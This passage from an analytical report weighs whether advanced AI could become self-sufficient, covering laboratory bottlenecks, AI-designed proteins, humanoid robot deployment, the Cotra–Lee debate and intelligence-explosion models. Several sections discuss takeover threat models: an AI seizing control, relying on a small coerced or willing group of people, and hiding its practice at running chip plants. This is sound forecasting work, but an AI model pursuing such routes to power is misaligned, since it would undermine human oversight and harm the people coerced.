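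Simulating movement takes a long time too. A program has to recalculate the forces on the atoms about every two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), so one second of motion takes about 500 trillion steps. The fastest purpose-built machines have managed roughly a million steps per second for tens of thousands of atoms. At that speed, simulating one second would take about 16 years, and simulating a single placement by Drexler's arm, which lasts a millionth of a second, would take about eight minutes. Extra computers allow larger simulations, or more of them at once, but they do much less to shorten a long one because each step depends on the one before. These speeds also depend on simplified formulas in which bonds usually can't break. Quantum calculations allow bonds to break but are at least thousands of times slower.

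A good designer could avoid many of these problems by choosing parts that are easy to predict. If the wanted reaction is favored over the unwanted one by an electronvolt, a prediction error of 0.1 electronvolts doesn't matter. Stiff parts also move less and in fewer ways, which is one reason Drexler preferred them. But this approach leaves fewer reactions to choose from, and nobody knows whether they would be enough to make a factory.

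Machine learning can sometimes replace simulation. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 can predict the folded shape of most proteins without simulating how they fold. This supports Yudkowsky's view, since many people had expected it to take much longer to solve the problem by computation. But AlphaFold2 was trained on well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over about fifty years. The published record of carbon and silicon mechanosynthesis is tiny by comparison, with a little over 700 attempts in CBN's three papers. An AI might need much less data than AlphaFold2 did, but it would probably still have to produce a lot.

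### When experiments set the pace

Suppose physical tests take up a fraction *f* of research time and thinking takes up the rest. If thinking becomes *s* times faster and the tests don't change,

research speed-up = 1 ÷ (*f* + (1 − *f*) ÷ *s*).

| Share of time spent on physical tests | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 10,000 times faster | Infinitely fast thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
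| 10% | 5.3 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 99 times | 100 times |

If tests take up half of research time, infinitely fast thinking would only double the pace of research. If they take up a tenth, the limit is tenfold. Beyond a certain point, extra speed is almost useless, and further gains have to come from needing fewer tests. In the first case, if an infinitely fast mind also needed only a tenth as many tests, research could go 20 times faster. Yudkowsky's claim that a superintelligence would learn more from each observation therefore matters more to his argument than his claim about its speed.

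If the project would otherwise take 60 years, which is titotal's minimum, infinitely fast thinking would cut the wait to 30 years if tests account for half of that time, or to six years if they account for a tenth. If the AI also needed only a tenth as many tests, the wait would be three years or about seven months, respectively. Depending on the assumptions, the project could finish years before its chips wore out or run out of working computers long before it succeeded.

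These figures assume that tests happen at today's rate, but few laboratories work on mechanosynthesis, and a rich project could pay for many more. The time saved would depend on whether the tests could run at the same time. If the project needed 200 tests of a week each, they would take nearly four years if each depended on the result of the last, but only 20 weeks if ten could run at once.

Running tests at the same time usually takes more of them, because no test can use the results of the others. For example, a team might want to find the shallowest depth at which a tool works, out of 1,024 possibilities. If each test takes a week, the team could test one depth at a time, halve the range with each result, and finish in ten weeks with ten tests. It could instead run 31 tests in the first week to narrow the range to 32 depths, then another 31 in the second week to find the answer, for a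 total of 62 tests. Testing 1,023 depths at once would take one week. A faster project would therefore need far more microscopes, pumps and skilled operators, which would make it more dependent on suppliers and harder to hide.

A reader of titotal's essay on diamond proposed assuming that each tenfold increase in total research has a 5% chance of producing a nanofactory if the earlier increases haven't. A millionfold increase would then have about a 26% chance. titotal answered that just building the facilities for so much research could easily take more than a year. The 5% is a guess, and an AI that did a million times as much thinking but only ten times as many experiments wouldn't really have done a million times as much research.

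They also disagreed about what history suggests. The reader argued that someone who reasoned like titotal in 1600 would have wrongly declared flying machines impossible. titotal replied that someone who said in 1600 that such machines were at least a century away would have been right. But the reader pointed out that progress was much slower then, so a century's delay in 1600 might correspond to only a few years now.

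Laboratory schedules can make physical work look like a larger share of research than it is. The AI company Anthropic gives an example from its own work in *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026). A contract laboratory measured a chemical sample with two instruments, one of which takes two or three minutes per run and the other about ten. The laboratory delivered its report four days after the first measurement. Anthropic's model Claude processed the raw files from both instruments within 25 minutes and calculated a purity of 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. Analysis and waiting in a queue took up most of the four days, and AI can shorten both. However, this was one routine sample, and the four days don't include making the chemical.

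### Proteins designed by AI

Anthropic's other experiment in the same work comes closer to the first rung of Drexler's ladder. Two Claude models designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein, as drugs often do. Designing a binder used to take a specialist weeks or months. The models worked for 24 or 48 hours without scientific guidance from people, using specialised design programs that other researchers had published. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested the proteins.

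| Model and method | Share of designs that bound |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all targets in one session | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, all targets in one session | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview, one target per session | 35.1% |
| Typical design campaign, by Anthropic's estimate | 10–15% |

Altogether, 354 of 1,320 designs worked, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one working design. Anthropic reported these results itself, and they haven't been through outside peer review (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*), but the independent tests make the basic finding fairly credible. The comparison with other campaigns is less reliable because those researchers had different targets and resources.

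The hit rates give a rough measure of how many tests better design can save. The models needed about 28% to 66% as many tests per success as Anthropic estimates is typical. That saving is useful, but far short of the thousandfold saving that would make experiments almost unnecessary. Results also varied widely around the average, and nobody could have been sure of them without making the proteins. On one target, up to 90% of designs worked, while on another, none of 90 designs did. The generally weaker model succeeded on a difficult target where the stronger one failed, and Anthropic doesn't know why.

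Making and testing proteins still takes weeks. If design used to take eight weeks and making and testing take three, cutting design to two days shortens a round from eleven weeks to a little over three. Even if the next model designed proteins instantly, a round would still take three weeks.

According to CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, a much more complicated task than designing a binder. Of the nearly 300 they built, 16 worked, or about 5%. Even that is impressive, because all the essential parts of a virus have to work together. But these viruses copy themselves with the machinery of living cells, so they are a long way from a factory that makes its own machinery.

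Neither result is strong evidence about whether an AI could build something that nature doesn't already make. AI has a large advantage with proteins because evolution has produced billions of working examples and laboratories have recorded many of them. A protein that sticks to a target also isn't a machine that can assemble other molecules. Even in drug development, better design would still leave the other "90 steps" before a new drug could go on sale, the head of Anthropic's life-sciences work told Tech Brew (2025).

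### Laboratories that run themselves

Anthropic had each set of designs made and tested, but its models didn't get to use the results to improve a second set. The experiment therefore measured how well the models could design proteins from existing knowledge, not how quickly they could learn from new tests. Learning from new tests would matter more for a nanofactory, because there is much less existing knowledge to draw on.

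In an autonomous laboratory, robots would carry out the tests and return the results to the AI. Adaptyv Bio, which sells laboratory tests and so has a commercial interest in the idea, describes a loop in which a general AI model plans the work, specialised programs design the molecules, and an automated laboratory makes and measures them. Such a loop could run all night and save the days that samples now spend waiting for someone to pick them up. It couldn't make cells grow faster, and it would work best on experiments that use standard equipment.

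There is still little evidence that AI can run such a laboratory without much help. Anthropic has opened a biology laboratory near San Francisco, where it is studying whether AI can control laboratory robots with little human involvement, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*. One obstacle, according to SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big*, is that AI models learn mathematics and programming partly by checking their answers, but biology often has no single reliable answer to check against. Anthropic is hiring biologists and building laboratories, which suggests it doesn't expect to solve biology by thought alone, at least with its current models.

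Mechanosynthesis would be harder to automate than protein tests. A protein laboratory can process hundreds of samples on standard plates, while CBN works with one probe at a time in a very cold vacuum. But CBN's microscope is already electronically controlled and shows immediately whether an attempt worked, so an AI could get feedback much sooner than from a cell culture.

### A discovery in existing data

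On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Company scientists gave its AI agents five examples of a type of enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and asked them to search public databases for interesting new ones. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They picked out 3,500 enzymes, then narrowed them to the 20 most promising, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for one of the enzymes. Some gene-editing tools come from bacterial systems with a similar pattern, so Anthropic suggested that the new system might lead to another tool.

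Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He had used Claude in his work for the past three years and had given it drafts of his unpublished findings. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times investigation, describes messages and documents that seem to confirm his extensive use of it. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on what he shared, but said he couldn't be sure and that it might be a coincidence. Anthropic says it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't see them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that the company had used his work.

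The dispute affects what the result shows about how fast AI can make discoveries. If the agents worked independently, they did in 21 hours what had taken a human group years to do alongside its other work. If they had learned from Mestre what to look for, their speed is much weaker evidence.

It matters less to the question of whether undiscovered facts are hidden in existing data, since Mestre also found the system in existing data. Both he and Anthropic's agents used results from the same 2022 experiment, which other scientists had run for their own reasons. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that people overlook much of what they could learn from their observations. But Anthropic hasn't established what the enzymes do, and finding out will take more laboratory experiments.

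### An AI adviser and untrained hands

An AI without robots would have to tell people what to do, and some of what they need to know is tacit knowledge, or skill that people have but haven't written down. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI could help people who lacked this knowledge. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked on a series of biology tasks over eight weeks. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

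Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group usually did somewhat better on individual tasks and tended to get further through the ones they didn't finish. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were consistent with anything from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

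The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect on the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete them, but far fewer did. With such low success rates, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success. The models date from the middle of 2025, and newer ones are much more capable. The participants may also have used the models badly. Four in ten never showed the AI a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone do a delicate task teaches more than reading about it.

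Advising novices is a hard test for an AI, and a project with money would hire trained technicians instead. That would work well for ordinary chemistry and biology, where contract laboratories already employ people with the right skills. Hiring would be harder for mechanosynthesis, because few people have ever done it. Even Oak Ridge's automated microscope needed a person to restore its tip. An AI might learn to do this itself after enough practice with the microscope. Until then, it would need the cooperation of some of the few people who know how.

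## How many people the AI supply chain still needs

Millions of people work in the mines, power stations and chip plants that AI depends on. In a 2026 conversation in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated how long AI will need them. Cotra works at METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. Lee writes the newsletter Understanding AI and has reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots. They discussed Cotra's milestone of self-sufficient AI, which could carry on without any people.

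### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it might exist within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of existing within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra's forecast depends on AI research speeding up first. In a later essay in Planned Obsolescence, she imagines removing either the people or the AIs from an industry and asks how much its output would fall. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines could make some progress without people. It reaches "parity" when losing the AIs would slow it more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when it would go faster without the people. Computer chess is already at supremacy, but she says no major industry has reached even adequacy. Tractors, for example, have made farmers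 vastly more productive but would stand idle if every farmer left.

She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. AIs could then learn physical skills from far less data than they need now. After that, she thinks, automating the mines, fabs and power plants behind AI would mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough robots for it to control.

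Those guesses would leave about five of her ten years for the physical work. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years just to get from a working prototype of a fully capable robot to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones, and he doesn't think anyone is close to building that prototype.

His caution comes from watching good machines spread slowly. Six years before the conversation, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, which are boxes on wheels that carry lunches at four miles an hour. They worked so well that he wrote they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, though he suspects that the robots need human maintenance and that delivering lunches isn't very profitable.

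Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology was ready. AI companies are keen to automate, and they could take over the work of suppliers that were too slow. Starship makes low profits on lunch deliveries, so it is a poor guide to chip plants, where an extra hour of production is worth far more. It may be a better guide to the thousands of ordinary firms further up the supply chain, which make things like seals and screws and have less to gain from expensive robots.

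### Robots made and robots at work

Humanoid robots are no longer rare. The research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000 shipped in 2025 (Fortune, 2026), a little below Denain and Rivière's estimate of 16,000. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives other counts for the same six months, ranging from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Counterpoint's total for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September (ITHome, *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力*, 2026).

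Cotra asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough and production was doubling every year. He accepted that manufacturing follows fairly predictable curves once it gets going. If companies ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026, roughly Counterpoint's projection, and double shipments every year, they would ship a total of about 102 million by the end of 2036. That is Lee's lower figure, and 2036 is the last year of Cotra's forecast. Production has recently grown faster than that, so the growth rate alone doesn't rule out her date.

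But most of these robots do little of the physical work an AI would need. Counterpoint found that more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research and collecting data, and another 19% were for jobs such as greeting and guiding visitors. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, or about 4,000 robots between them. In December, one of the firm's analysts still described factory and warehouse use as proof of concept.

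City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes one of the better-documented cases, a Chinese wheel-bearing plant where fifteen humanoids load parts. They succeed more than 98% of the time, but each load takes 35 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. Together they handled a little over 60,000 parts in a year. At 15 seconds each, one person could have done that in 250 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work.

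AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoids, has proposed a measure that would expose this kind of gap. As PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback* explains, it works out roughly as

effective hours = active robots × hours each works unaided × (output ÷ standard output for the task).

With a skilled worker as the standard, the bearing plant's fifteen robots produced about 250 effective hours in their first year, or 17 each.

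Results elsewhere vary with the task. A humanoid from the American company Figure sorted 12,732 packages in a ten-hour shift, while a competing intern sorted 12,924, according to heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*. On a Chinese seat-belt line, a robot took as little as 12.9 seconds to cut the thread in a hole, which had taken a worker about 18 seconds, according to company figures in Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). Soft materials are harder for robots to handle. Aitu, which makes robots for clothing factories, says its machines separate pieces of one type of fabric correctly 97% of the time. But its chief executive put their overall efficiency at only 20% to 30% of a person's in 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

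Each of these robots repeats a single operation at a station people have prepared for it. Aitu's general manager told Xinhua that humanoids still can't run a whole production flow without people. City News Service reports that they aren't expected to do more technical work in car plants, such as welding or assembling wiring, for at least another eight years. That would leave very little of Cotra's ten years.

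### Brains, hands and wear

Cotra thinks robots' AI limits them more than their bodies do. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots much more useful almost overnight. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too, especially the hands, which have less fine control and fewer touch sensors than human hands.

The bearing plant partly supports Cotra's view. Its robots couldn't hold the parts steadily at first, but engineers solved this with about 15,000 practice grasps and repeated changes to the software and grip force. Denain and Rivière point out that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. Agility, another American robot maker, gives its humanoid simple grippers because customers care more about strength and durability than about human-like fingers, according to Instrumental's *How Much Complexity Do Humanoid Hands Need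 for Manufacturing?*.

However, moving boxes is much easier than repairing a vacuum pump. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that robots lack the sensors to record what human hands feel, so they can't collect the data an AI might learn dexterity from. If he is right, inadequate robot hardware is also slowing progress in the AI that controls it. Sensors are improving, and Honda has built a robot hand with 288 channels of touch sensing, but a sensitive hand still has to withstand factory work.

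Durability worries Lee at least as much as dexterity. A person can work for decades and heal from a cut finger, but a robot that went back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor would be useless to most businesses. Figure AI says in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* that its earlier model worked at a BMW plant for more than 1,250 hours, or about seven months of 40-hour weeks, with few hardware failures. The forearm failed most often. Honda says its hand has completed 450,000 test cycles. If the hand handled a package every 2.8 seconds, as Figure's robot did, it would reach that number in about two weeks of continuous work. The machines passed these tests, so their working lives could be much longer.

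Working life matters because it determines what a robot's labour costs:

cost per human-equivalent hour = price ÷ (working hours before it wears out × pace relative to a person).

A humanoid system costs 2.2 to 4.9 million Czech koruna, or very roughly $100,000 to $230,000, according to a study cited in Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*. If a $100,000 robot works at 40% of a person's pace, like those in the bearing plant, and lasts 1,250 hours, it costs $200 for each hour of human work it replaces, before power and repairs. If it lasts 10,000 hours, the cost falls to $25, close to the $20 or so that an American manual worker earns. Aitu estimates that its robot could pay for itself in about 18 months, but Centrum.cz reports that nobody has publicly documented such a payback on a factory line.

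A short working life would matter less if the fleet were growing quickly, because most of the robots would be new. In the example where production doubles every year, about 77 million robots would be in use at the end of 2036 if each lasted two years, but only about a million if each lasted a week. So Cotra's scenario doesn't require robots as durable as people, but they would have to last far longer than the ones Lee worries about.

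Lee also raised the possibility that some human abilities can't be reproduced with motors and steel. Aeroplanes outperform birds in many ways, but engineers are still far from building a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. Cotra replied that AIs might skip humanoids and develop small self-copying machines based partly on biology, though Lee thought that might take decades. Cotra's ten-year forecast therefore includes some chance of success by this route, which evidence about factory robots can't rule out.

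### The last 1%

Lee expects companies to keep choosing specialised machines over humanoids because the specialised machines are cheaper and tougher. A robot bolted to the floor might do 95% to 99% of a job while a person brings it parts and fixes it when it jams. China's output fits this pattern. In 2025 the country made 556,000 industrial robots and 12,800 humanoids, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. A company that automates this way can produce much more per worker but still needs some workers.

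How many people such a system needs depends heavily on how often its robots fail. If a person has to clear each failure,

people on duty = robots × share of tasks that fail × (time to clear a failure ÷ time per task).

The table assumes ten million robots that take 37.5 seconds per task, as in the bearing plant, and failures that take two minutes to clear.

| Success rate | Time between failures for each robot | Robots per person | People on duty |
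|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 31 minutes | 16 | 640,000 |
| 99% | About an hour | 31 | 320,000 |
| 99.9% | 10 hours | 310 | 32,000 |
| 99.99% | 4 days | 3,100 | 3,200 |

The best reported trials are near the third row. An AgiBot robot ran for 140 hours on an electronics line with a 99.9% success rate, according to IIoT World. In another company's trial, reported by Xinhua, a robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, so its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.13%. Both results are for narrow tasks. Ayanna Howard, the dean of engineering at Ohio State University, watched a livestream of Figure's robots sorting packages and saw them place some with the barcode facing the wrong way and knock one off the belt. She said the machines still looked more like a "science project" than something ready for real logistics, according to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate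 24-hour sorting in livestream*.

Going from 98% to 99.99% would cut the number of attendants by a factor of 200. But Lee recalls that Waymo's self-driving cars handled about 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that their progress from there to 99.99% was much harder to forecast than anyone expected. That is a reason to doubt Cotra's timetable, though it also makes it hard to be confident that factory robots will take decades to make the same step.

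Until then, factories have a strong reason to keep people nearby. A factory that is 99% reliable loses about five hours of production a month, and stopping a production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*. At $10,000 a minute, five hours would cost $3 million.

The people would also have to be in the right places. Lee's examples include mines, logging, climbing telephone poles and crawling under buildings to connect cables. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, somebody has to be there when the robots get stuck. Keeping one person on site around the clock takes about 4.2 full-time employees, since a week has 168 hours and each employee works about 40. If the supply chain had 100,000 sites like this, it would need about 420,000 people, even if most of them had almost nothing to do.

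That number is invented, and an AI could reduce it. A travelling crew could handle repairs that can wait, and robots with different tools might rescue one another. Cotra imagined millions of robots doing nearly everything, with perhaps only thousands of people to help. Lee didn't find that plausible, though he wasn't sure whether the number of people needed would be in the millions or the hundreds of millions.

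### What chip workers know

Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left their machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Much of the workers' skill is tacit knowledge, and thousands of people in Taiwan each know something specific, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a certain fault. AI Impacts points out that engineers learn these things through apprenticeship and experience, and that other organisations have found them hard to copy.

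TSMC, which has more than 80,000 employees, delayed the start of production at its first Arizona plant from 2024 to 2025 because it couldn't find enough people who knew how to install the equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan. In October 2024, the head of its American business said that the share of working chips in the plant's early production was about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. Tacit knowledge can evidently move to a new country within a few years when people who have it go there to teach, but this example doesn't show how long it would take without them.

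Cotra answers that companies could train AI on the workers' tasks while the workers are still there, because automating those tasks would be profitable. Cotra also argues that a more intelligent AI could recover missing knowledge by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving by trial and error.

Lee questioned whether automation would pay as well as Cotra thinks. He supposed that chip plants had already automated most of their routine tasks, and that replacing the remaining workers would save their wages without making the plants much faster. Cotra replied that the larger reward would come from building more plants, since AI companies want far more chips than TSMC can make. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but he suspected that a shortage of unwritten expertise, not physical labour, limits expansion. The Arizona delay suggests that a shortage of skilled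 people does limit expansion, which gives companies a good reason to try to capture what those people know.

Semiconductor, electronics and photonics companies in the United States and Canada ordered almost twice as many robots in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, according to American Machinist's *Robot Demand Surges as Manufacturing Expands* (2026). This is only weak evidence that chip plants are buying more robots, because the figure also covers ordinary electronics factories.

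Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, pointed out that profit might not motivate companies to automate every part of the supply chain, since they have less reason to spend a fortune training an AI to make one obscure component. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to solve this problem. Programmers once automated arithmetic and chess separately, but language models learned to write essays, answer history questions and program at about the same time, because their training covered so much. She expects physical work to follow the same pattern.

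It hasn't happened yet in the factories described above. The bearing plant's robots needed 15,000 attempts to learn to grip one family of parts. Learning in a chip plant would be much slower, since a chip takes about three months to make. An AI that had to wait for finished chips before each change could make only about 20 rounds of changes in five years. It could learn faster by testing wafers partway through production and trying many settings at once, as human engineers do.

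Five years is a useful figure because AI processors wear out after roughly five to seven years. Suppose they last six, and the number in use had been doubling every year until the people disappeared. Most of the processors would then be fairly new, so seven-eighths would still work after three years, half after five, and none after six. An AI that could relearn chipmaking in five years might survive on the remaining half, but it would fail if relearning took the decades that Lee thinks possible. It could stretch its supply by keeping some processors switched off as spares, though it would also have to keep the power and cooling running.

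A blog post by dnhkng argues that any AI would need human cooperation to make its chips for at least a decade, because nobody can extract tacit knowledge from people who refuse to share it. This is a strong objection to a plan in which an AI seizes control first and learns chipmaking afterwards, but a much weaker one to Cotra's forecast, in which employers spend years teaching their workers' jobs to machines. AI Impacts adds that an AI could be sure of its skills only if it had practised them, and that practising running a chip plant or a power grid would be hard to hide. In Cotra's forecast the AI wouldn't have to hide it, because people would be paying it to do the work.

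### From tens of millions to a thousand

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee didn't object to the number. She would like someone to replace the guess with a count. It would cover every stage of AI production and record what people do, what machines do, and how many of each it takes to support millions of AIs. Repeating the count over time would show how quickly the number of people needed was shrinking.

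Counting the people the AI supply chain needs requires deciding who is essential. Chip engineers need food, housing and doctors. If every essential worker, including those who support other workers, depended on half of another person's labour, the total would be twice the number who work directly on AI. The answer also depends on how long the supply chain has to keep running. A power grid might fail within days of losing its operators, but existing data centres could run for years after the last chip designer left.

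Cotra suggests tracking when the number of people the AI supply chain needs falls to a million, then 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000. These milestones would come before full self-sufficiency, and she thinks at least one of them will matter more to policymakers than self-sufficiency itself. Once AI needed only a few thousand people or fewer, it might get by with a small group who were coerced or had willingly taken its side.

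She also asks how skilled the remaining people would have to be. In one version, a thousand unskilled workers wear cameras and earpieces, and an AI tells them what to do. Lee expects an AI to be able to run a society this way a decade or more before robots can replace the workers, but he thinks it would need tens of millions of people. He said that if a thousand human bodies were enough, the AI could instead use robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them.

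Hong and colleagues' biology trial had disappointing results, which is some reason to doubt that earpieces would be enough. Newer models may well be better teachers, but learners have less room for error in a chip plant than in a biology lab.

As the supply chain needs fewer people, Cotra expects a confusing period in which AIs do most of the research, robots are everywhere and nobody can tell whether the last few human workers are replaceable, because the only conclusive test would be to remove them.

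Both debaters named things to watch over the next two or three years. Cotra wants to know whether robot hands are still poor because a great one would cost something like $100 million to build or because nobody knows how to build one. She would also track how many humanoids companies make, how well general-purpose robots cope with changes in their surroundings, and how many tasks in chip plants and power stations pass from people to machines. If general-purpose robotics stagnated, she would forecast a later date for the robot route.

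Lee will be watching humanoid robots, especially their cost and how easy they are to repair. He would accept poor hands if the robots were cheap and reliable enough, since factories could fit their machines with bigger knobs. He would conclude he was wrong if the number of humanoids rose rapidly, even if they weren't very good. Shipments have nearly quadrupled in a year, but many of the robots are dancing, greeting visitors or collecting data, so a rise in their effective working hours would be a much better reason for him to change his mind.

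## Whether an AI needs self-sufficiency to grow or to take power

An AI that still relied on millions of people could become much more capable using the chips it already had, and it might also gain control over those people. A shortage of new chips would mainly affect how capable it became. Whether it gained control would depend more on what people could be paid, persuaded or forced to do.

### Growth on chips already installed

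Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, sort intelligence explosions by what the AI improves. In a software explosion, it improves only algorithms, data and code. In an AI-technology explosion, it also designs better chips for existing plants to make. In a full-stack explosion, it expands chip production too, so the whole supply chain has to grow. They expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country, and a full-stack explosion to spread it across many countries and industries. The software explosion, which needs the supply chain least, is therefore the most likely to produce a local takeoff.

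The chips already installed could run a very large staff of AI researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write). In one test, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a working day. At that rate, OpenAI's models could do the work of 20 million researchers, though the paper allows for a factor of ten either way, while the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert researcher would need no more computing power than today's models.

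If the researchers are software, making the software twice as efficient provides twice as many of them on the same chips. Whether progress then speeds up depends on

*r* = doublings of software efficiency ÷ doublings of research input.

If *r* is 1, each doubling of efficiency adds just enough research for the next doubling to take the same amount of time. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if it is below 1, each takes longer and progress fades.

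Chan and colleagues use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. On their averages, each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took four and a half months, nine would take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months,

and progress would by then be more than ten times faster than at the start. That is well within the working life of a processor. But continuing the series forever would take only about 19 months, at which point software efficiency would be infinite, so the model must break down somewhere before then.

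The speed also depends on the averages' implication that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery. Growth models usually assume that it less than doubles the rate, because researchers get in each other's way and repeat each other's work. If discovery were only proportional to the number of researchers, with *r* unchanged, the 17 months would become almost two years.

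The uncertainty about *r* itself matters more. In two of the three areas, the 90% range extends below 1, where there would be no acceleration. The data also come from years when companies were rapidly adding chips. Some software improvements work well only in very large training runs, so some of the apparent software progress may have come from the added chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make *r* lower with a fixed stock of chips.

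In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a weaker claim that does not depend on a feedback loop. They expect about a century's worth of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, even if computing power stops growing. They reason that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's total intellectual labour grows hundreds of times faster. Much of the resulting technology would still have to be tested and built, so it would still face delays in laboratories and factories.

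### Experiments need chips too

AI researchers test ideas by training models, so extra researchers may help little without extra chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other. They studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded between 2014 and 2024 as computing power became much cheaper relative to wages.

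They got opposite answers depending on how they measured computing power. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity of substitution σ was 2.58, which means researchers can easily make up for a lack of chips. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at the size of its biggest models, σ was −0.10. σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make extra researchers useless without extra experiments.

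The evidence can't settle which is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that research always used a third as much computing power as training. They took that ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that OpenAI's experiments that year used nine times as much computing power as its final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the estimate of σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but it could if the true ratio changed over the years.

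Even if chips and researchers are complements, there can be some acceleration before the chips become the limit. With a fixed number of chips and unlimited free researchers, the standard formula gives

greatest rise in research effort = (1 ÷ chips' share of research spending)^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)).

The table assumes that chips account for two-thirds of spending, which is consistent with an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model.

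| σ | Greatest rise in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times |
| 0.7 | 2.6 times |
| 0.9 | 38 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is imprecise enough to allow a σ of about 0.7. So if that way of counting is right, unlimited AI researchers might make research two or three times faster, but couldn't keep accelerating it on the same chips. Better use of small experiments would raise that limit. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from much smaller ones, and an AI might learn to do this more reliably.

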